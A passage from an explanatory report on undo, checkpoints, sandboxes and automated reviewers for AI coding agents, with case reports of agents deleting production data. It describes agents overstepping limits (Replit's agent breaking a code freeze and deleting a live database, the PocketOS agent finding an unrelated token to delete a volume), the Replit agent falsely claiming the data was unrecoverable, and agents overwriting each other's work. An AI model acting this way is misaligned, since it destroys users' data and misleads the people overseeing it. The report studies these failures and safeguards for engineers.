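| The agent repeated tool calls | OpenAI Agents (3), LiveKit (2), Vercel AI (1) |
| A retry repeated a charge, or the software processed an incoming message twice | n8n (3), OpenClaw (6) |
| Rewinding left outside systems as they were | Google ADK (4) |
| Undo affected unrelated agents | Cursor (4) |

The counts are weak evidence of which framework is safer, because popular frameworks attract more reports. Several of the faults were unrelated to checkpoints. But the faults appeared in products with very different designs, so one careless developer is unlikely to be the cause.

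The obvious fix is to store the reference number where a restore cannot erase it. Sah and colleagues went further and computed each number from the task and the exact content of the request, so that a restarted program making an identical request would get the same number. But if the restored agent words the payment note slightly differently, the number changes. And if the shop owes Bob two payments of $500 within one task, the bank would ignore the second.

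Zheng and colleagues instead propose a separate program that would log every irreversible request. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the log. If only the reference number or the time had changed, the program would return the old reply without paying again. If the amount or the recipient had changed, it would block the request until somebody confirmed it was new. They had not built this program when they published the paper, and they acknowledge that the language model could make mistakes.

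Neither saving progress before an action nor saving it afterwards reliably prevents faults. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and caused a failure between the action and the saving of the checkpoint. An agent that acts first may act twice, while one that saves first may, once restored, believe it has already paid when it has not. Recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first.

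The same researchers restored checkpoints in 1,735 runs across five frameworks, on tasks that mostly involved files, databases and command lines. In 67.7 percent of the runs, at least one of three replays took a different path that could affect the outcome. This much larger sample suggests that restored agents often do not repeat what they did before. Only 2.3 percent of the runs left an outside effect that the restored agent no longer knew about, but few of the tasks had outside effects.

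Divergence can be useful when an agent failed the first time. AgentRewind's agents did better because they received a note telling them to try something else, which is what an operator wants after a failure. But while a second attempt at repairing code should differ from the first, a second attempt at the same payment should be identical, and a checkpoint does not record which the operator wants.

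### Separate branches and the moment of the merge

Another kind of fault appears when several agents work on the same files. Programmers usually give each agent its own branch, a separate line of versions in Git that starts from a shared snapshot. Each agent can then work without waiting for the others, and a programmer can discard a bad branch. Afterwards, Git merges the branches into one version.

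Suppose one of the shop's agents speeds up the website by storing each price in temporary memory after its first lookup. It also changes the existing price-update function to clear the stored copy. Meanwhile, a second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Both changes pass their tests, and Git merges them without a conflict. But when the shop uses the new function to lower a price from $100 to $80, the website keeps charging $100. The example comes from *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026).

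The branches hid this conflict until the merge, because neither agent could see the rule that the other was introducing or breaking. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) also finds that testing each agent's branch separately reveals nothing wrong. Git reports a conflict only when two branches change the same or neighboring lines, so a merge without reported conflicts is weak evidence that the changes are compatible. In an example from *CooperBench* (2026), one agent rewrote a section of code in which another had added functions, and those functions were missing after a merge that reported no conflicts.

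In Perrow's terms, a branch gives each agent slack while it works, and merging couples their work again. By then, each agent may have built a great deal on an assumption that no longer holds.

#### What parallel work does to time and correctness

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; released in October 2026 ahead of its journal volume) compared four ways of ordering the work of a team of agents. The agents could work one after another, all at once with little regard for order, or in parallel while waiting for any task that the plan listed as coming first. In the fourth method, they waited in the same way and also took turns whenever one agent's work touched something that another was reading or changing. The researchers tried these methods on four coding tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in turn as the planner and as the workers, and averaged five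 runs of each.

The results depended on how well the planner understood the task. The first task had detailed instructions that mentioned every important dependency. Working in parallel made the work up to 2.4 times as fast and about 26 percent cheaper, and later agents repaired earlier agents' mistakes. The second and third tasks had vaguer descriptions, and the planners produced faulty plans whatever the order of work.

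The trade-off was clearest in the fourth task, for which the researchers wrote the plan themselves. The agents had to remove an outdated option from Django, a toolkit for building websites. One agent changed the central definition and three others updated the code that used it.

| Order of work | Time compared with one after another | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | Same | Correct |
| Parallel, following the planned order | About 40% less | Errors from missed dependencies |
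| Parallel, with the missed dependencies added | About 19% less | Correct |

The planner found the missed dependencies only after the researchers showed it the failed plan. About half of the time saved by parallel work remained once the agents waited for each other where necessary. The paper uses the same task to explain how such errors arise. The first agent deletes the option and a stored value, but a rarely used section of the second agent's code still reads that value. The second agent waits for the first to finish, as planned, but the plan does not mention the value. Two agents also change the same test file, and the version kept after the merge can pass its tests without testing what one of the agents intended.

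Four tasks are too few to estimate how much parallel work usually reduces correctness. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of 155 pairs of requests in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In each pair, two programmers independently ask for changes to the same software. Some pairs require both changes to be made to the same piece of code, and others require the two changes to work together. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs, and the table gives the percentage in which the combined result met both requests.

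| Who did the work | Requests that compete for the same code | Requests that have to fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two agents in parallel, exchanging messages at set points | 22 | 71 |

Bad programming does not fully explain the drop. When parallel agents failed on competing requests, each agent's half passed its own tests in 58 percent of cases. The researchers also tried three ways of merging the halves, including one that used a language model to resolve conflicts, and counted a success if any of them worked. Messages between agents helped only a little, partly because agents read them too late or agreed on a design and then did not follow it.

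These experiments used requests chosen to interfere with each other, so their failure rates are much higher than a company should expect. When Xia and colleagues built tasks in which one change altered something the other relied on, the combination failed in 105 of 108 runs. But when they had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes from Django's history, only one of 834 runs failed this way. They caution that the real changes had already been reviewed, which may have removed most of the conflicts.

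Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, simulated merging 107,026 changes that coding agents had proposed to public projects, and 27.67 percent conflicted with the existing code. This figure is probably too high, because the sample left out every proposal that a project had accepted. It also counts only conflicts that Git can detect, which are less dangerous because Git stops the merge and somebody has to look. The rate of hidden conflicts in everyday work is unknown.

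### Undoing one agent's work and losing another's

If agents share a folder instead of using separate branches, undo can destroy good work. In October 2025, the code editor Cursor had just introduced a version that let users run several agents at once. In a post on the company's forum, *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a user reported that undoing one agent's changes had also undone those of every other active agent. Someone replied that this looked like a critical regression and suggested installing a newer version.

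Another post on the forum, *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, describes the opposite fault. Cursor's reply confirmed that returning to a checkpoint did not fully reverse the changes subagents had made, and recommended a Git reset instead. But a full reset applies to the whole folder, so it can discard other agents' uncommitted changes. The two reports show that undoing one agent's changes is harder than returning a folder to its state at a given time, because a snapshot of the folder does not record which agent made which change. Two reports are too few to establish how common these faults are.

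Showing agents the history of each other's edits can lead them to overwrite more of each other's work. Mediratta and colleagues had agents work in turn and let some see the previous agent's edit history, to test whether this would improve the combined result or cause more overwriting. With the history, the share of handovers in which an agent overwrote much of its predecessor's work rose from 15 to 30 percent. In runs where each agent had two turns, the share in which agents restored their own overwritten code rose from 15 to 39 percent. The transcripts suggest a reason. Agents without the history sometimes treated the earlier code as part of the existing program and built on it, while agents with the history often compared the other agent's edits with their own instructions and replaced them as failed attempts. The history also made earlier code easy to restore with Git.

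Even with a perfect record, the shop would have to decide how much to undo. Suppose one of its agents changes the format of customer addresses, a second writes a shipping program that uses the new format, and a third corrects spelling mistakes on the home page. Undoing only the first agent's work would break the shipping program, but restoring the whole folder would needlessly lose the spelling corrections. Mraz and colleagues propose that the software coordinating the agents record everything each agent reads and writes, so that it can undo the first agent's changes and the work that relied on them, and leave the rest alone. This limits the domino effect to agents that depend on each other, but the record has to be complete, and an agent can pick up a fact from almost anything it reads.

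*CoAgent* (2026) describes a system that tries to avoid most of this undoing. Agents work at the same time, and the system notifies an agent when another changes something it may rely on. The notified agent decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected part of its work. If two changes took effect in the wrong order, the system reverses and reapplies them. On ten tasks with many conflicts, the system was 1.4 times as fast as running agents one after another, and its correctness stayed within 5 percent of theirs. In 5 percent of trials with an inexpensive model, a notified agent misjudged whether a change mattered. The system can reorder a change only if it came with an exact way to reverse it, so it could reorder a mistaken edit to the address format but not an email a customer has already received.

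## Observation of deployed agents and their safeguards

The runtimes in the experiments could restore an agent's files and conversation together, and DeltaBox could also restore running programs. The coding agents in use at the end of 2026 could undo much less, as their makers acknowledge in their documentation.

### What a rewind restores

According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. If the online shop's agent works on one prompt for 40 minutes and goes wrong in the last five, restoring the files discards all 40 minutes of edits. AgentRewind saved a checkpoint before every decision the model made, so its checkpoints were much closer together.

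A rewind restores only some kinds of changes.

| What changed | Does a rewind restore it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| A file the agent changed with its editing tool | Yes | Git |
| A file the agent deleted or moved with a shell command | No | Git, if someone had committed the file |
| A file a subagent edited | Usually not | Git |
| A file the user or another session edited | Normally not, unless this session edited it too | Git |
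| A linked file, whose contents are also reachable from another location | No, Claude Code skips it and shows a warning | Reversing the edit by hand |
| A remote database | No | A backup |
| A deployed website | No | Deploying the earlier version |

Shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system, are probably the most important gap because coding agents use them all the time. The shop's agent could change the format of customer addresses by editing three files with its editing tool or by running a script that rewrites 300. A rewind reverses the edits but not the script's changes, and the user may not have noticed which method the agent chose. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same gap in another coding agent.

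Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. These limits determine *C*, the time until the last clean copy expires, in the condition for a clean undo. The pricing error that nobody noticed for ten days would fall within the 30 days, but a programmer who had sent more than 100 further prompts in the same session would already have lost the checkpoint. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

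Companies that build agents with Anthropic's software kit have to turn on file checkpoints themselves. According to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, rewinding restores files but not the conversation, so the agent still has a record of edits that were undone. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, agents restored this way completed far fewer tasks than agents with full rewinding. The kit's checkpoints also don't cover outside services, and none of the 12 frameworks that Zheng and colleagues surveyed guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

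Conductor, another program for coding with Claude, restores the code and permanently deletes all later messages. According to Conductor, Claude then has no record of the failed attempt. AgentRewind's agents did much worse without a note about what had gone wrong, so it makes sense for a Conductor user to describe the failure in the next prompt.

### Sandboxes and separate copies

Makers differ more in their sandbox defaults. The table shows what happens to an agent's shell commands if the user changes no settings.

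| Agent | Sandbox | Files it can change | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | On | Typically those in the current workspace | Off |
| Cursor | On | Those in the workspace | Blocks unauthorized connections |
| Zed, a code editor with an agent | On | Those in the project, except Git's own records | Off |
| Claude Code | Off | Any that the user can change, subject to permission checks | Open, subject to permission checks |

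The entries come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Terminal*, Zed and Anthropic. Users can usually give an agent more permissions. Codex has a "Full access" setting that, according to OpenAI, removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI does not offer this option to its own staff. Its *Running Codex safely* lists settings that require Codex to stay in a sandbox and get approval before contacting unfamiliar internet domains.

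When Claude Code's sandbox is switched on, it covers only shell commands, not the agent's file tools or its connections to outside services. If the sandbox cannot start (for example, because a component is missing), Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. The agent may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, or it runs without a check. Administrators can prevent commands from running outside the sandbox in both cases.

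In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* still listed sandboxing and auto mode as off by default. In auto mode, a classifier replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default and left the sandbox off. A new user's main protection is therefore a classifier meant to recognize dangerous commands, with no fixed boundary to limit the damage if it fails.

An agent can also delete work that neither a sandbox nor a rewind protects. A sandbox protects files outside the project folder but lets the agent change those inside it, and Claude Code's rewind does not restore files deleted by shell commands. If the shop's agent uses such a command to delete an afternoon of uncommitted work from the project, the sandbox allows the deletion and the rewind cannot undo it.

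Zed introduced its ban on changing Git's records to stop an agent from planting a script there that Git would later run outside the sandbox. The ban also helps protect the work that programmers have already committed.

For parallel work, Anthropic suggests Git worktrees, which give each branch its own folder. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the online version of Claude Code also checks that an agent sends its changes only to the branch set up for it. Branches separate the agents' files but not their databases, so ten agents in ten worktrees may all write to the same test database unless the team gives each one a copy. Claude Code's checkpoints do not provide those copies.

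### Memories that survive a rollback

Many agents now keep notes between sessions. Claude Code, for example, saves some of what it learns and loads it when the next session starts. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly notes that all prices include tax and makes a faulty change based on that note. The programmers can reverse the change with Git, but this won't remove a note stored outside the project, and the agent will read it again in the next session.

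Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed research on agents whose behavior depends on saved information. They sorted 435 works by the operations each one dealt with. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information and 200 with writing it, but only 27, about 6 percent, offered any kind of rollback. They also observe that coding agents work on files under version control but do not use it for their own memories.

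The count measures what researchers have written about, not how many products can undo actions. The 435 works include benchmarks, surveys and background theory, which wouldn't be expected to contain a rollback function. The count of 27 also combines three different abilities: restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues write that undoing outside effects is rarer than the total suggests.

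The exact number is also uncertain. When a second person classified 236 of the works, the two classifiers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. Such disagreements could change the count of 27 by several works, but could hardly bring it close to 269. More troublingly, the survey found that none of the 27 works reported how often recovery succeeded, how much was lost or what resources it required.

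### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best available figures on everyday agent use. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API. Claude judged each call from its context, including how risky it was, whether a person was involved and whether it could be reversed.

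Claude judged 0.8 percent of the actions irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. About 80 percent of all the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

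The study's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Zhai and colleagues would call that compensatable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, so the 0.8 percent probably includes actions from both their last two classes. Irreversible actions are also not always dangerous. Automatic meeting reminders, which nobody can unsend, averaged 1.7 on the study's ten-point risk scale. Fixes deployed to live web applications scored 3.6, although a company can often restore the previous version.

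The share would probably look different if the researchers had sampled whole tasks instead of individual calls. A coding agent may edit files 50 times before it sends one message, and each edit counts as much as the message. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most work is easy to reverse. The researchers also could not tell real actions from tests, and they saw only agents that used Anthropic's models.

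#### Small shares and many actions

Even a small share matters when agents act thousands of times. Let *q* be the fraction of actions that are irreversible and *p* the fraction of those that are wrong. Each action then has a chance *pq* of being an irreversible error. If errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

The study gives *q* = 0.008 but no error rate. If one irreversible action in 100 is wrong (*p* = 0.01), each action has a 0.00008 chance of being an irreversible error, or one in 12,500.

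- In 100 actions, perhaps one long task, the chance of at least one such error is 0.8 percent.
- In 10,000 actions, or 100 such tasks, it is 55 percent.

The result depends heavily on the agent's task. If the shop's agent makes ten calls to correct an invoice, and one charges a card and another sends an email, *q* is 0.2. At the same error rate, the chance of at least one irreversible error in 100 actions rises from 0.8 percent to 18 percent.

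Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may email ten wrong customers in a row. If irreversible errors always came in batches of ten and the average error rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one in 10,000 actions would fall from 55 percent to about 8 percent, but each incident would be ten times as large. People may also check irreversible actions more carefully than others, which would lower *p*.

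### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic also measured how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the period from when it starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

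The researchers think users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The second approach relies much more on undo, because the agent has already acted by the time a user interrupts. It therefore suits editing files but not charging a card.

People were also less involved in harder work. On the public interface, 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent for highly complex ones. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the researchers caution that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

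#### Fewer prompts

Sandboxing removes the need for many approvals. *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of Anthropic's experience by the software company ZenML, reports that permission prompts fell by 84 percent after Anthropic introduced the sandbox.

OpenAI has a second model review requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

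Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a similar system, which blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines. About 7 percent of chats in that mode are interrupted at least once.

The quality of the automated reviewer therefore matters more than it used to. OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent went too far, for example by doing something irreversible. In Anthropic's test, its classifier missed 17 percent of 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude Code had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the change's history.

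OpenAI's reviewer also never sees what happens inside the sandbox, so it would not examine the deletion of the shop's uncommitted work. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

### Whether safer surroundings lead to more autonomy

Several measurements fit the idea that people respond to better safeguards by giving agents more freedom. Experienced users auto-approve agents' actions more often. Anthropic reports that the longest 0.1 percent of Claude Code's turns, or stretches of uninterrupted work, lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes in early January 2026, although the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

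None of these figures isolates the effect of a sandbox or an undo function. Anthropic introduced its sandbox in October 2025, while the longest turns were getting longer, but users had to switch it on, and the company was also improving the rest of the product. Success on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled in the same months that interventions fell, so people may have stepped in less because they had less to correct. Experienced users may also differ from new ones because people who distrust the agent give up early. The fall in prompts after sandboxing comes closest to a direct measurement, but it does not show that people then gave the agent riskier work.

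The evidence about the makers' own decisions is clearer. Anthropic says it gives Claude Code the freedom to edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier partly because programmers can review those edits through version control. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a broader change, in which the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, access it would have refused a year earlier. According to the company, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

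More autonomy within a sandbox does little harm if the boundary holds and the work inside is backed up. Too many approval prompts can be dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to Full Access, a mode in which Codex has no sandbox. They also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes. A tolerable sandbox may therefore keep some users from removing every limit. Trębacz and colleagues do not say how many users switched to Full Access or how many came back once the prompts became rarer.

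A company could separate these effects by giving a sandbox to a random half of its new users and comparing what the two groups let their agents do outside it. Counting permission prompts would not be enough, because a sandbox reduces them even if nobody's behavior changes.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, give a reason to expect people to become less careful even without better safeguards. They draw on research into the Challenger disaster, in which each shuttle flight that survived damage to its seals made the next launch easier to approve. They argue that AI companies likewise treat an uneventful release as proof of safety. Their evidence comes from three disasters, so it shows how this can happen but not how often it ends badly. They write about companies that develop AI, so applying their argument to a shop that uses a coding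 agent extends it beyond the cases they discuss.

The shop could make the same mistake. At the earlier probabilities, with *q* at 0.8 percent and *p* at 1 percent, its agents would have an 85 percent chance of completing 2,000 actions without an irreversible error. If *p* were twice as high, the chance would still be 73 percent. The shop would therefore learn very little about which error rate it had from a clean record over 2,000 actions.

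## Case reports of deleted data

Published reports of failures show how a mistake gets past each safeguard and what happens when people try to reverse it. The best-documented deletions by coding agents affected customers of two hosting companies, Replit in July 2025 and Railway in April 2026. In both cases, people believed for a time that the data was permanently lost, although a copy existed.

### Replit, July 2025

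Replit hosts apps and offers an agent that builds them from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software businesses. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission.

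The freeze was only an instruction to the language model, and Replit had no mechanism to enforce it. When Lemkin tried another freeze on July 20, the agent broke it within seconds, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Replit's apps then used a single database for development and live data, which SaaStr had not realized. A separate copy of the data for development would have contained the damage.

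The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model can give a plausible reason for an action even if that reason did not influence it. Lemkin also did not publish his full prompts, as The Stack points out, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the agent's steps. There is better evidence for the deletion itself, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it and called it unacceptable.

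The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. According to The Stack, Replit's introductory documentation already explained that returning to a checkpoint also reverses database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while HackerNoon credits Replit with the recovery. Judging by the dated posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin announced the recovery within about a day of announcing the deletion.

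Replit had designed that rollback for the development environment. It probably worked on the live data only because both used the same database. If so, the lack of separation that exposed the live data to the agent also made the deletion reversible. The agent's false claim could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

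Replit began separating development databases from live ones the following Monday, according to HackerNoon. On August 1, it also gave the agent access to the company's documentation (Replit, 2025), which should make false claims about rollback less likely.

The separation does not stop every deletion. The agent now works on the development database, but according to Replit, publishing an app applies that database's structural changes to the live database, including deleted tables and columns. If the online shop's agent removed a column of delivery notes during development, the live notes would disappear when a programmer published the app. The shop could then restore the live database to an earlier state. Replit's *Data recovery* lists seven days of history on the Core plan, which would not have been enough for the earlier pricing error.

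### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, described the loss of its database in an April 25 post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the loss happened "yesterday afternoon" and called April 23 the day before it, so the date was Friday, April 24. The account below follows his post.

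1. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that a credential did not match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a unit of storage.
3. To do so, it searched for an access token (a kind of password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses.
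4. The token also allowed deletions. The agent sent one request, and Railway's servers carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they went too. The whole deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token covered the whole account, and that the deletion took effect at once. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. Crane presented this as a confession. The explanation fits the agent's commands, but neither company's account includes separate evidence for it.

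Three safeguards should have made the deletion harmless or reversible. The staging environment should have contained the mistake, but the token also worked in the live environment. The backups were in the wrong place. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the API, the interface through which programs send requests, and deletions made that way had no such delay.

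#### Two days without the data

Crane restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. He spent the day rebuilding bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe's payment records. Nobody had kept these records as backups, so they were fortuitous buffers in Perrow's sense. External effects like these usually make undo harder, but here they helped Crane work out what the database had contained.

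The restored database was three months old and had no record of customers who had signed up since, but Stripe went on billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks. This is the output commit problem on the scale of a whole business, because restoring the database did not reverse the payments.

Crane wrote that he had waited "30+ hours" for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. Many news reports, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, instead described a 30-hour outage. By the time he published the post, his customers were working again with the old backup, though with large gaps.

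On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, 2026). Crane's post quotes a reply Cooper sent soon after the deletion, so the 30 minutes must have started at a later contact. The recovery was apparently complete (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

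The data came from "disaster backups", which Railway keeps at another site in case hardware fails or a data center is lost. They were not meant for mistaken deletions by an agent, but they worked for this one. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, although the data still existed. At Three Mile Island, a valve indicator similarly misled operators about the valve's actual position.

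Crane knew about the deletion within ten minutes, and restoring the data took half an hour. Finding out that a copy existed and reaching somebody who could use it took nearly all of the two days in between.

### Delayed deletion as slack

Railway had built its 48-hour delay before the incident. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains how it works. When a user deletes a volume, a program marks it with a future deletion time and emails the administrators. If somebody cancels within 48 hours, the program removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data on disk. However, a request without a particular option skipped the delay and deleted the volume immediately.

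Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that, after the incident, the company had extended the delay to deletions through the API. Railway also extended it to the backups. In the timing condition for a clean undo, this raises the time until a deletion becomes final from zero to 48 hours. The agent can still send the request in an instant, but its speed matters much less. With the delay, Crane could have restored the volume himself on Friday afternoon.

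The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes the shop's volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reads the email over the weekend, the data is gone by 5 p.m. on Sunday, before the programmers return to work. A four-day delay would cover ordinary weekends, but it would also mean storing unwanted data for longer.

Users have also lost data in ways that the delay does not cover. In May 2026, docrocket-mad posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* on Railway's user forum, asking for help after a database command removed the contents of a live database. The volume had not been deleted, so there was none to restore, and a reply explained that Railway could not reverse individual database commands. A reply in another thread, *Production Data Loss*, said that Railway cannot recover a volume that a user has wiped rather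 than deleted. An agent with broad access can destroy the same records in any of these ways.

Slack, such as a delay before deletion, can also cause problems. According to the thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, one user could not install a new copy of a program because the old volume still counted toward a storage limit while it awaited deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another user, meirelon, saw a deleted volume still on the list, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful command. A message saying that the volume would remain for 48 hours would probably have prevented the confusion.

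### Three less certain cases

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. For one comparison, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved instructions. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared because the outdated instructions did not mention them.

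The agent noticed the damage within minutes and told the developer. Part of the data was recovered from backups and other sources, but the developer still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site. This account comes from the developer's own Reddit post, but the mechanism is credible because Prisma was supposed to empty the shadow database. Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma 8 has no shadow database or reset command. This removes the hazard, as Dulac and colleagues recommended, instead of adding another warning.

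The evidence for a case in September is thinner because it comes from a single Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer wrote in the post that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. If the agent used a shell command, the developer would have needed Git to restore the files, and the command may also have removed Git's own records.

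In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, about a month before its premiere. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the edited material. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 later denied that an agent was responsible.

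*Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, and postponed the premiere until 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again. The case is good evidence of how much damage a failed backup can do, but it is weak evidence about agents, because a named broadcaster's investigation contradicts the anonymous sources who blamed one.

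### The cases compared

| Case | Boundary crossed | Surviving copy | Who could restore it | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | From development to live data, in one shared database | A checkpoint | Lemkin or Replit | About a day |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | From staging to live data, through a stray token | Railway's off-site backup, and an older one from three months before | Railway, for the recent data | About two days |
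| Personal website, July 2026 | From a scratch database to the live one, through a wrong address | Backups and other sources, in part | The developer, in part | An unplanned rebuild |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Perhaps none, as the files were in the agent's project | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Television edit, October 2026 | Disputed | Raw footage | The editors, by repeating their work | Premiere moved to 2027 |

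The time lost depends much more on what kind of copy survived than on how fast the deletion was. A checkpoint or a full backup restores the finished work, whereas raw footage only lets people redo the work.

#### Credentials that ignore the boundary

At PocketOS, the staging environment did not protect the live data because the agent could read a file containing a token that worked everywhere. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one environment. Abdelwahab lists a type that could be, but concedes that the setup process did not make this option obvious and that the easiest route gave the token too much access. A sandbox that hid unrelated files from the agent or a network rule that blocked requests to Railway would also have helped.

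#### Backups that fail with the original

A backup is most useful if it fails for different reasons than the original. Suppose the shop's database and its backup each have a 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 percent. If one in ten losses of the database also destroys the backup, the chance rises to about 0.11 percent, 11 times as high. At PocketOS, the backups were on the same volume that was deleted, so deleting it was certain to destroy them.

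Copies kept in different places can still fail for the same reason. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 describes a series of backups on Railway that all copied an empty database, because the records had disappeared before the oldest backup was made. Railway eventually recovered the data another way.

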